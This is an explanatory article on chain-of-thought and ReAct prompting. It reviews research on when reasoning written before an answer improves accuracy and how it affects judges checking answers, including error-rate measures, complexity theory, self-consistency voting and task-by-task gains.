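# Chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting: does reasoning written before an answer make the answer easier to verify?

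## What it means for written reasoning to help check an answer

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write intermediate steps before it answers, either by instructing it to or by showing it examples. ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is a prompt format in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions such as searches, and reads the result of each action before continuing. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google added actions in *ReAct* (2022).

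Both groups claimed that the model would be right more often and that people could see how it had reached its answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but left open how fully the text accounts for the model's computation. Someone who needs a reliable answer wants both benefits, but they require separate evidence.

### How a model produces text

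A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has already written.

When a model answers a question *q* directly, it draws its answer *a* from the distribution P(*a* | *q*). If it writes some reasoning *r* first, it draws the reasoning from P(*r* | *q*) and then the answer from P(*a* | *q*, *r*). The reasoning becomes part of the input, much as if the user had typed it into the question. A correct intermediate result makes the right answer more likely, and an incorrect one can lead to a wrong answer. The model cannot delete an incorrect line and can only contradict it in later text.

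Order matters for the same reason. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it, and Wei and colleagues found that placing the reasoning there gave about the same accuracy as using no reasoning.

### One question in three formats

The prompts Yao and colleagues wrote include exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to follow. One asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The table paraphrases three versions of the answer. People wrote all three, so they illustrate the formats and not a model's performance.

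| Format | Text between the question and the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | *Arthur's Magazine* |
| Chain-of-thought | *Arthur's Magazine* dates from 1844 and *First for Women* from 1989. 1844 is earlier. | *Arthur's Magazine* |
| ReAct | Thought: look up both magazines and compare their dates. Action: search for *Arthur's Magazine*. Observation: an American literary periodical, 1844–1846. Thought: that gives 1844; now the other one. Action: search for *First for Women*. Observation: a women's magazine, started in 1989. Thought: 1844 is earlier. Action: finish. | *Arthur's Magazine* |

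In the chain-of-thought format, both dates come from what the model retained of its training text. If it wrote 1839 instead of 1989, the line would look just as sound and the comparison would still be valid, but the answer would be wrong. In the ReAct format, the model's thoughts only add text to the context, but its actions bring in outside information, so the dates appear in observations written by the search tool. Yao and colleagues argue that readers can therefore tell what the model looked up from what it supplied itself.

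There are two usual ways to get a model to write a chain of thought. The first is to put examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did with eight examples. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the same example included its steps, the model wrote out the subtraction and the addition and answered 9. The second way is to give an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" without any examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

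### Models that reason without being asked

Chain-of-thought prompting changes the prompt without changing the model. A reasoning model has been trained to write long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the user asks. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone, without first training the model to imitate example solutions, and the model still developed long chains of thought with self-correction.

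*What Is Reasoning*, a developer's explainer, uses the open model GPT-OSS to explain that reasoning is ordinary text. The model writes a marker that opens a scratch section, then its reasoning, then another marker that opens the final answer. Software sends the reasoning and the answer to different places.

Users of the strongest current models often cannot turn reasoning off. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to do so. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects such requests and offers a scale of effort instead. Other models still let users turn reasoning off, and some reason on certain prompts but not others. *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that GPT-5.6 models may write no reasoning tokens on a prompt they treat as easy, even at a high effort setting. A 2022 experiment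 that compared answers with and without reasoning may thus have no exact counterpart on a 2026 model, and the closest substitute is often a comparison of low effort with high.

The reasoning is also mostly hidden from users. OpenAI shows them a summary instead of the raw text, though they pay for the raw text and it takes up room in the model's context. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Anthropic likewise returns at most a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and on its newer models the summary is hidden unless the user asks for it. When these models use tools, they can reason between tool calls, which is close to the alternation that ReAct produced by prompting.

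### Three questions in one phrase

The statement that reasoning "improves verification" can mean several things, and some notation from Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, helps to separate them. The generator is the model whose answer is under check. Given a question, it produces reasoning and an answer, (*r*, *a*) = *G*(*q*). A judge is a model that someone asks whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better. It may see only the question and the answer, *J*(*q*, *a*), or the generator's reasoning as well, *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*). With that in hand, there are three questions:

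1. Is the generator's own answer more often right when it reasons first? Nobody checks anything here.
2. Does a judge give better verdicts when it writes reasoning of its own before the verdict? The generator's reasoning can stay hidden throughout.
3. Does a judge, or a person, catch more of the generator's mistakes after reading the generator's reasoning?

An experiment on one of these questions seldom settles another. Wei and colleagues measured how many maths problems the generator solved, but did not test judges. Tu and colleagues varied whether judges could see the generator's reasoning, but had every judge give its verdict directly, so their results don't show whether a judge should write its own reasoning first.

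Written reasoning can make a generator more accurate while making its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator answering directly gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a reader who sees only the answers accepts one in five of the wrong ones, or four in total. When the generator reasons first, it gets 94 right, but the reader finds the reasoning persuasive and accepts three in five of the wrong answers, or 3.6 on average. The total fell only because the generator made fewer mistakes, since the reader became three times as likely to accept any given one. Someone who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had made the answers easier to check.

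In all three cases, the goal is a correct answer, which is not quite the same as good reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer to a maths problem and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Tu and colleagues note that correct reasoning usually implies a correct answer, but flawed reasoning can lead to one too. A judge that rejects a correct answer because of a bad step has therefore still made an error.

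### Measuring a checker

A checker, whether a judge, a person or a program, can go wrong in two directions, and a single score tends to hide which. Four quantities are enough to describe what happens:

- The base rate is the share of answers that are right before any checking.
- Agreement with the truth is the share of all verdicts that are correct, counting both right answers passed and wrong answers rejected.
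- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes.
- The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong.

Reasoning by the generator changes the base rate *b*, the share of answers that are correct, while reasoning by the judge, or letting the judge see the generator's reasoning, changes how often the judge accepts wrong answers (*FA*) and rejects correct ones (*FR*). Agreement, the share of answers the judge classifies correctly, equals *b*(1 − *FR*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *FA*). When *b* is high, few answers are wrong, so accepting wrong answers barely lowers agreement.

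Take 100 answers, of which 94 are right and 6 are wrong, and three imaginary checkers.

| Checker | Right answers passed (of 94) | Wrong answers passed (of 6) | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 94 | 6 | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| Looks for errors | 85 | 1 | 90% | 17% | 10% |

Of the 100 answers, 94 are right, so the checker that passes everything has the highest agreement, 94%, without checking anything. The checker that looks for errors catches five of the six wrong answers but also rejects nine right ones, which lowers its agreement to 90%. It is still clearly more useful to a user, because 85 of the 86 answers it passes are right, or about 99%, compared with 94% with no check. The user then has to look again at the 14 rejected answers, nine of which are right.

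A checker that rejects every answer fails in the opposite way, but it would score perfectly on a count of caught mistakes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore uses as its main measure the share of faults caught minus the share of correct answers flagged. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 programs per condition, between 68 and 75 in each condition rejected every case they checked, and these accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections.

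Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers rejected. This average, 1 − (*FA* + *FR*)/2 in the terms above, does not change with the base rate if the checker's error rates are fixed. Both of the useless checkers in the table score 50%, and the one that looks for errors scores 87%. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of a set of responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues want judges for comparing models with one another, which justifies the equal weights. Someone for whom one accepted mistake is worse than ten needless rejections would need to give accepted mistakes more weight.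 The problem with plain accuracy mostly disappears when a judge picks the better of two answers, because the labels are then balanced.

The names of these measures vary between papers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. In the example from Collot and colleagues, it is the share of violations that a judge catches, which is nearly the reverse. Tu and colleagues call accepted mistakes "overconfidence" and rejected correct answers "conservativeness". Their tables give both as shares of all answers, so to get the error rates, a reader has to divide the first by the share of answers that are wrong and the second by the share that are correct.

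That division changes how one of Tu and colleagues' results looks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and got 94.0% right. The same model then judged those answers with and without the reasoning. With the reasoning, it accepted 99.0% of all answers. False rejection fell from 24% to almost zero, but false acceptance rose from 40% to 87%, or from 12 to 26 of the 30 wrong answers. Because most of the answers were right, the judge's overall agreement with the truth still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 57%.

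Thirty wrong answers is a small sample, but the same judge behaved similarly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions of which the generator answered only 23.2% correctly. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 50% to 86%. This time agreement fell, from 58.2% to 33.2%. The judge accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate on both sets, but agreement was 94.6% on the first and 33.2% on Natural Questions because the generator was right far more often on the first.

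## How reasoning written before an answer changes the answer

When a model reasons first, it could write any of a great many chains for the same question, and some of them make the right answer more likely than others do. The overall probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is therefore a sum over every chain *r* the model might write:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *q*) · P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

Each term multiplies the chance of writing a particular chain by the chance of then giving the answer *a*, so a model can go wrong by writing a bad chain, or by writing a good one and then giving an answer that doesn't follow from it.

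The table applies the sum to the cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 more bought), with invented probabilities and only three possible chains.

| Chain | Chance of writing it | Chance of then answering 9 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, and nothing more | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

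The products add up to about 0.60, so the model answers correctly about 60% of the time, even though the most likely single chain stops too early and usually leads to the answer 3.

This sum can differ from the probability of giving the same answer directly, because a language model's probabilities are not all consistent with one another. If they were, the two would be equal and reasoning would change nothing. A model that answers directly has no chain in its context, and nothing in its training guarantees that the result will match the sum. Theorists have offered two main reasons why the direct answer is often worse. One concerns how much a model can compute before it writes its first token, and the other concerns which facts appeared together in its training text.

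### Written steps lengthen the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through these layers once, in order. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time and can combine information from different positions, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out about 60 steps in sequence before it outputs a token. A longer text adds arithmetic to each step without adding steps.

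Some problems need more rounds than that. In a long expression with nested brackets, the inner brackets have to be evaluated before the outer ones. If the model writes down the value of an inner bracket, that value becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts with it at the first layer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens it writes.

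"Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought" proves that writing out steps before answering matters for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To simplify the proofs, it uses arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number fits into one token. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which a transformer that answers directly must get some problems wrong. If the transformer writes out its steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, and the width does not have to grow with the size of the problem.

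The impossibility half of the proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is close to how real hardware behaves. The second is that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger.

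Feng and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed size can solve a broad class of dynamic programming problems if it writes down each intermediate answer. Dynamic programming means solving a problem through a series of smaller ones and reusing their answers.

The same group then trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, with a million examples per dataset, to test whether training would find the weights that the proof shows exist. Three-layer models trained on worked steps were nearly perfect at every difficulty, while models trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. On systems of five equations, the model wrote worked solutions of about 500 tokens almost without error. On the arithmetic task, accuracy stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training examples lacked a step and contained a corrupted token.

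How many steps does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered this for inputs of length *n*:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
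| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a limited number of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or open. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer that answers at once cannot simulate every such machine on long enough inputs. Writing a logarithmic number of steps first adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that it makes solvable. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions) and small changes to the standard design. The upper limits hold with or without those design changes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a related result by Li and colleagues that, for networks with fixed precision, written steps let a transformer with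 a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't show whether a large model needs reasoning for a particular short sum. They also don't apply to questions like when *First for Women* started, because extra computation cannot supply a date the model didn't retain.

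### Written steps connect facts learned separately

Reasoning can still help with factual questions when the answer depends on two facts that seldom appear together. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital but rarely describe its climate, which is covered on the city's own page. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then draw on what it learned from text about Paris.

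Suppose a model is given *A* and must predict *C*, and the two are linked only through *B*. Then P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) · P(*B* | *A*), summed over the possible values of *B*. This has the same form as the sum over chains, with *B* as the reasoning. If the training text often contains *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, the model can estimate both factors well even if the text never contains *A* with *C*.

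Prystawski and colleagues proved this for a simple case, a row of variables in which each depends on the one before and the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. They assumed a training objective that pulls the model towards a uniform guess wherever it has no data. The direct estimate for two distant variables is then just the uniform guess, while the chained estimate mixes that guess with the truth, so it is always closer to the truth.

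They then trained transformers on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 two-valued variables, and kept certain pairs of variables from appearing together. When the training samples contained small groups of closely related variables, the models estimated those held-out pairs much better if they first generated values for variables in between. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Generating irrelevant variables did not help.

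The benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the training data. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, reasoning gave no substantial advantage. When the variables grouped in a sample had little to do with one another, the models learned no reliable links to chain together, and their estimates drifted towards each value's overall frequency. Reasoning was also unnecessary for pairs of variables that often appeared together in training, because the models' direct estimates were already almost perfect.

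The steps add no new information about the world, so they are only as good as the links behind them.

### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

The sum over chains has far too many terms to compute, but sampling can approximate it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
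2. Sample many complete outputs, with enough randomness that the chains differ.
3. Discard the chains, count the final answers, and return the most common one.

The usual alternative at the time was greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so produces a single chain. In the apple example, following the most likely chain would usually give 3, while a vote would favour 9 because two different chains lead to it.

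Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, Google's largest language model at the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. These scores are old, but they show how much voting helped on a set where the model still had much room to improve. Weighting each vote by its output's length-adjusted probability gave about the same accuracy (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its outputs, right or wrong.

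Taking a majority vote over several samples makes the model's likeliest answer even more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and someone draws 21 independent samples. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 17% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. If 40% of the samples give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer will usually get the most votes. Voting therefore works best when a model makes many different mistakes, and worst when most of its chains make the same one.

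The 83% figure also doesn't carry over to a model's average accuracy on a test. Suppose that, on two-answer questions, a single sample is right 90% of the time for half the questions and 30% of the time for the other half, an average of 60%. With 21 votes, the model gets nearly all of the easier half right but only about 3% of the harder half, so its accuracy falls to about 51%.

Self-consistency needs answers that software can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could extend to free text, given a good way to tell whether two answers agree. In either case, it only changes which answer the generator returns, without checking whether that answer is correct.

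### Longer chains and their errors

Each step a chain depends on can introduce an error. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and a single error makes the answer wrong, a five-step chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time and a twenty-step chain succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To reach 77% with twenty steps, the model would need to get each step right about 98.7% of the time.

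Real chains do not fully meet these assumptions. A model may correct an error in later text, and a wrong step sometimes still leads to the right answer. Steps that follow from a misreading of the question, however, tend to be wrong together. The calculation is most useful as a warning that even a small error rate per step makes an error likely somewhere in a long chain.

Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances for error. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) analyze this trade-off in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*. They treat answering as a choice among *N* options and argue that the error of a single choice grows as *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the model's internal representation of a text can vary. Splitting the task into *n* equal steps leaves *N*^(1/*n*)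 options at each step. Adding up the errors of the steps gives an upper limit on the total error, proportional to *n* · *N*^(2/(*dn*)).

The table evaluates this for 10,000 possible answers and *d* = 4. Only the relative sizes of the errors matter.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 21.3 |

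In general, the error is smallest when each step has *e*^(*d*/2) options, which is about 7.4 here, and the number of steps is (2/*d*) ln *N*, or about 4.6. Dividing a step that has fewer options than that increases the error. For example, a question with four possible answers has a relative error of 2 when the model chooses directly and 2.8 when it chooses in two steps with two options each.

This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that a model allowed more steps can always compute at least as much. Their constructions carry out every step perfectly, whereas Nadgir and colleagues consider steps that a model learned from limited data and sometimes gets wrong. Nadgir and colleagues also assume that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and errs only in choosing among them, which suits mathematics and logic better than creative writing.

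The evidence from small transformers trained on artificial tasks matches the theory well: extra depth hurt when each step had few options and helped when it had many. The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues varied the prompt to get shorter or longer reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems and from DeepSeek-V3 on problems from the American AIME competition. Errors were generally lowest at a medium length. However, they had grouped the AIME problems to give the clearest signal, and the hardest group still showed no clear optimum. They write that these experiments "do not definitively prove" that an optimal length exists. Their theory also predicts that the best length shrinks as models become more capable, so a length that suits one model may be too long for a more capable successor.

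### Whether the content of the steps matters

If reasoning helps partly by giving the model more computation, perhaps meaningless tokens would help too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. They trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. With twelve strings in the list, the model was right 100% of the time when dots preceded its answer. Without dots, it was right 66% of the time, close to chance, although it had trained for five times as many steps. On a second puzzle, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with real reasoning steps.

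Dots have no content to read, but the network still computes something at each dot's position that later layers can use. In 3SUM, each position can add up a different pair of strings. These computations run in parallel, so the dots make the computation wider but not longer, and a transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still within TC⁰. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) illustrates this limit with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A chain of real steps only has to be about as long as the string, while a chain of dots alone would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length. The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position.

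The models in Pfau and colleagues' experiments learned to use filler dots only when their training included written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another. Training on dots alone gave no benefit, and nearly every run that trained on solutions whose later steps used earlier results, as most human reasoning does, also showed none. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of 2023, gained nothing from filler on standard tests. Some later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, do gain, but only by a few percentage points on competition maths.

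Other experiments let the model write its own reasoning but changed the worked examples in the prompt. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) replaced the numbers in worked maths examples with Greek letters, producing lines such as "α + λ = π". PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM, solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly, 27.4% with normal worked examples and 25.7% with the Greek letters. On a sorting task, examples with larger numbers than those in the questions raised accuracy from 60.6% to 80.0%, possibly because they made it clearer that the task was to sort.

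Some changes to the worked examples did lower accuracy, though. Using invented athletes and activities cut it from 93.7% to 79.7% on questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible, compared with 71.1% for direct answers. Deleting the numbers or dates, instead of replacing them, removed the benefit of the examples. In a later version of the work, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) conclude that worked examples may do more to convey the task than to teach the model how to solve it.

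That conclusion is about the examples in the prompt, so someone writing a prompt can worry less about an example's particular numbers than about whether its format fits the task. It doesn't justify ignoring errors in the reasoning the model writes. PaLM still wrote its own chain for each new question, using that question's numbers, and a wrong number there could still lead to a wrong answer.

Developers often teach small models to reason by training them to imitate the output of larger ones. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of reasoning text: raw output from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, summaries of that output, explanations of it written afterwards, and short, correct derivations produced by a program.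 Raw R1 output gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the correct derivations helped least.

The R1 output trained the models best, but readers found it the hardest to follow. A separate group of 25 readers rated each kind of text. For qualities such as being easy to follow, the R1 output scored between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5, and the correct derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. A score of 3.4 suggests that the text is tiring to read but still makes sense. R1's output is also much longer than the derivations, so length may account for some of its advantage in training. The readers only gave ratings, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught more mistakes in the clearer versions.

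Models can also do part of the work without writing it down. The sum over chains still holds, but more of the work then happens within the second factor, P(*a* | *q*, *r*), where a reader of the chain cannot follow it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examines what models compute before the chain begins, and suggests that on simple tasks their early internal states may already contain a rough version of what follows. On harder tasks, which a model cannot complete in a single pass, it still has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

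## Deciding when to ask for reasoning first

The first large gains from written reasoning came on maths problems. Wei and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 17.9% to 56.9% by including eight worked examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the words "Let's think step by step", which raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

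In later experiments, the same instruction improved performance a lot on some kinds of task, hardly at all on others, and made it worse on a few. The earlier results had led many people to expect it to help with nearly any question that takes some thought.

### Gains by kind of task

For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first went through 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons.

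| Kind of task | Average gain from reasoning first |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic (sorting words, finding a shortest path) | 14.2 points |
| Maths | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else combined | 0.7 points (56.1% to 56.8%) |

Even the 0.7-point gain may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

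They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and tests of language understanding. One commonsense question is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. It takes some thought, but there is no agreed formal system for answering it, as there is for 12 × 4. Including worked examples in the prompt, instead of only an instruction, had little effect on which tasks benefited.

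Outside maths and formal logic, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain from reasoning. Of those, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two multiple-choice exams that cover many school and university subjects. Most of the models also gained on StrategyQA, whose questions were written to require several steps. But needing several steps was not enough by itself, since reasoning brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, which also requires a model to connect several facts.

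To find out why the two exams benefited, Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where one appeared. Direct answers to the rest were almost as accurate as answers with reasoning. The sign sometimes appears only in the response, so a user can't apply this test exactly before asking, but can usually guess whether working out the answer would involve writing an equation.

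### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a maths problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, but Kelly says that this is 20% too many. The first step is to work out that 48 is 1.2 times the correct number, and the second is to divide 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

Sprague and colleagues tested which part benefits from written reasoning. They had models write the plan in a formal language: a Python program for maths and a set of logical statements for logic. They then compared three ways of finishing the job:

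- The model gave the answer straight after the plan.
- The model worked through the plan step by step in writing.
- Ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter, ran the plan.

On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the improvement over a direct answer. Most of the improvement came from tracking intermediate results, especially in maths. This fits the theory that written steps lengthen the computation.

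Software did better still in most cases, even though Sprague and colleagues marked a maths plan as wrong whenever the software couldn't run it. They also used a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. So when a model can write and run code, it's usually better to have it calculate in code than in prose. Written reasoning is still useful when the model can't run code, or when the problem is hard to turn into a program.

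### Being right on average and being right every time

For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used the 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that make up GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt, whereas most experiments ask each question only once. In one prompt, they told the model to give only the answer, and in another, to think step by step.

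The step-by-step prompt generally raised average accuracy among five models without built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 11.7. GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant.

The results changed when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right all 25 times. Sonnet 3.5 still gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got worse, including Gemini Pro 1.5, which lost 17.2 points.

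An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a model that answers directly gets an easy question right every time and a hard one right 20% of the time, an average of 60%. With reasoning, it gets the easy question right 98% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time, so the average rises to 79%. But its chance of getting the easy question right 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%. Getting the hard question right 25 times in a row is practically impossible with or without reasoning.

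The average matters more to someone who asks a question once, while the count of perfect runs matters to someone who builds a model into a product and can't tolerate occasional mistakes on questions it normally gets right. Self-consistency would fix the mistakes on the easy question in the example, but it takes several times as much computation, and a single step-by-step answer already took 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) longer than a direct one.

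Meincke and colleagues also tested models with no instruction at all. Many wrote some reasoning anyway, so telling a model to give just the answer can lower its accuracy by preventing reasoning it would have written by default.

### Models that already reason

In the same experiment, the step-by-step prompt helped reasoning models very little. Scores rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. Answers took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 extra seconds. Since these models reason even without the prompt, the comparison measures only the value of the extra instruction.

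The effort setting is a more effective control. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at every effort setting, from low ($0.82 per task) to max ($3.26 per task). The model's overall score rose with each costlier setting, and at each setting no other model matched its score for less money. The score combines tests of coding, office work, factual knowledge and other areas, so these results show that more effort helps on a mixture of hard tasks, but not how much it helps in maths.

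If a model still has a switch for its reasoning, turning it off may not stop all of the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of six models, found that the switch worked well on yes-or-no questions, less well on multiple choice and least well on open-ended questions, where models often kept writing out their reasoning in the answer itself. Asking a model to work step by step could also bring the reasoning back while the switch was off. Comparing the two settings can therefore understate what reasoning contributes, particularly on open-ended questions, so it is worth reading a few of the "off" answers before trusting the comparison.

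### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse at a task when they think it through. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models six such tasks from psychology. Reasoning considerably lowered the accuracy of leading models on three of the tasks and had mixed effects on the others.

The largest gap was in artificial grammar learning, where OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. In this task, the researchers show the model strings of letters generated by hidden rules, then ask whether a new string follows the same rules. People can often sense which strings belong without being able to state the rules, and trying to state them tends to make their judgements worse.

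That figure compares two different models, so other differences in their training may explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues also found drops when they prompted the same model to reason, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself hurt performance. A plausible explanation is that the model writes down a simple but wrong rule and then applies it, whereas its direct answer would have drawn on many weak similarities between the strings.

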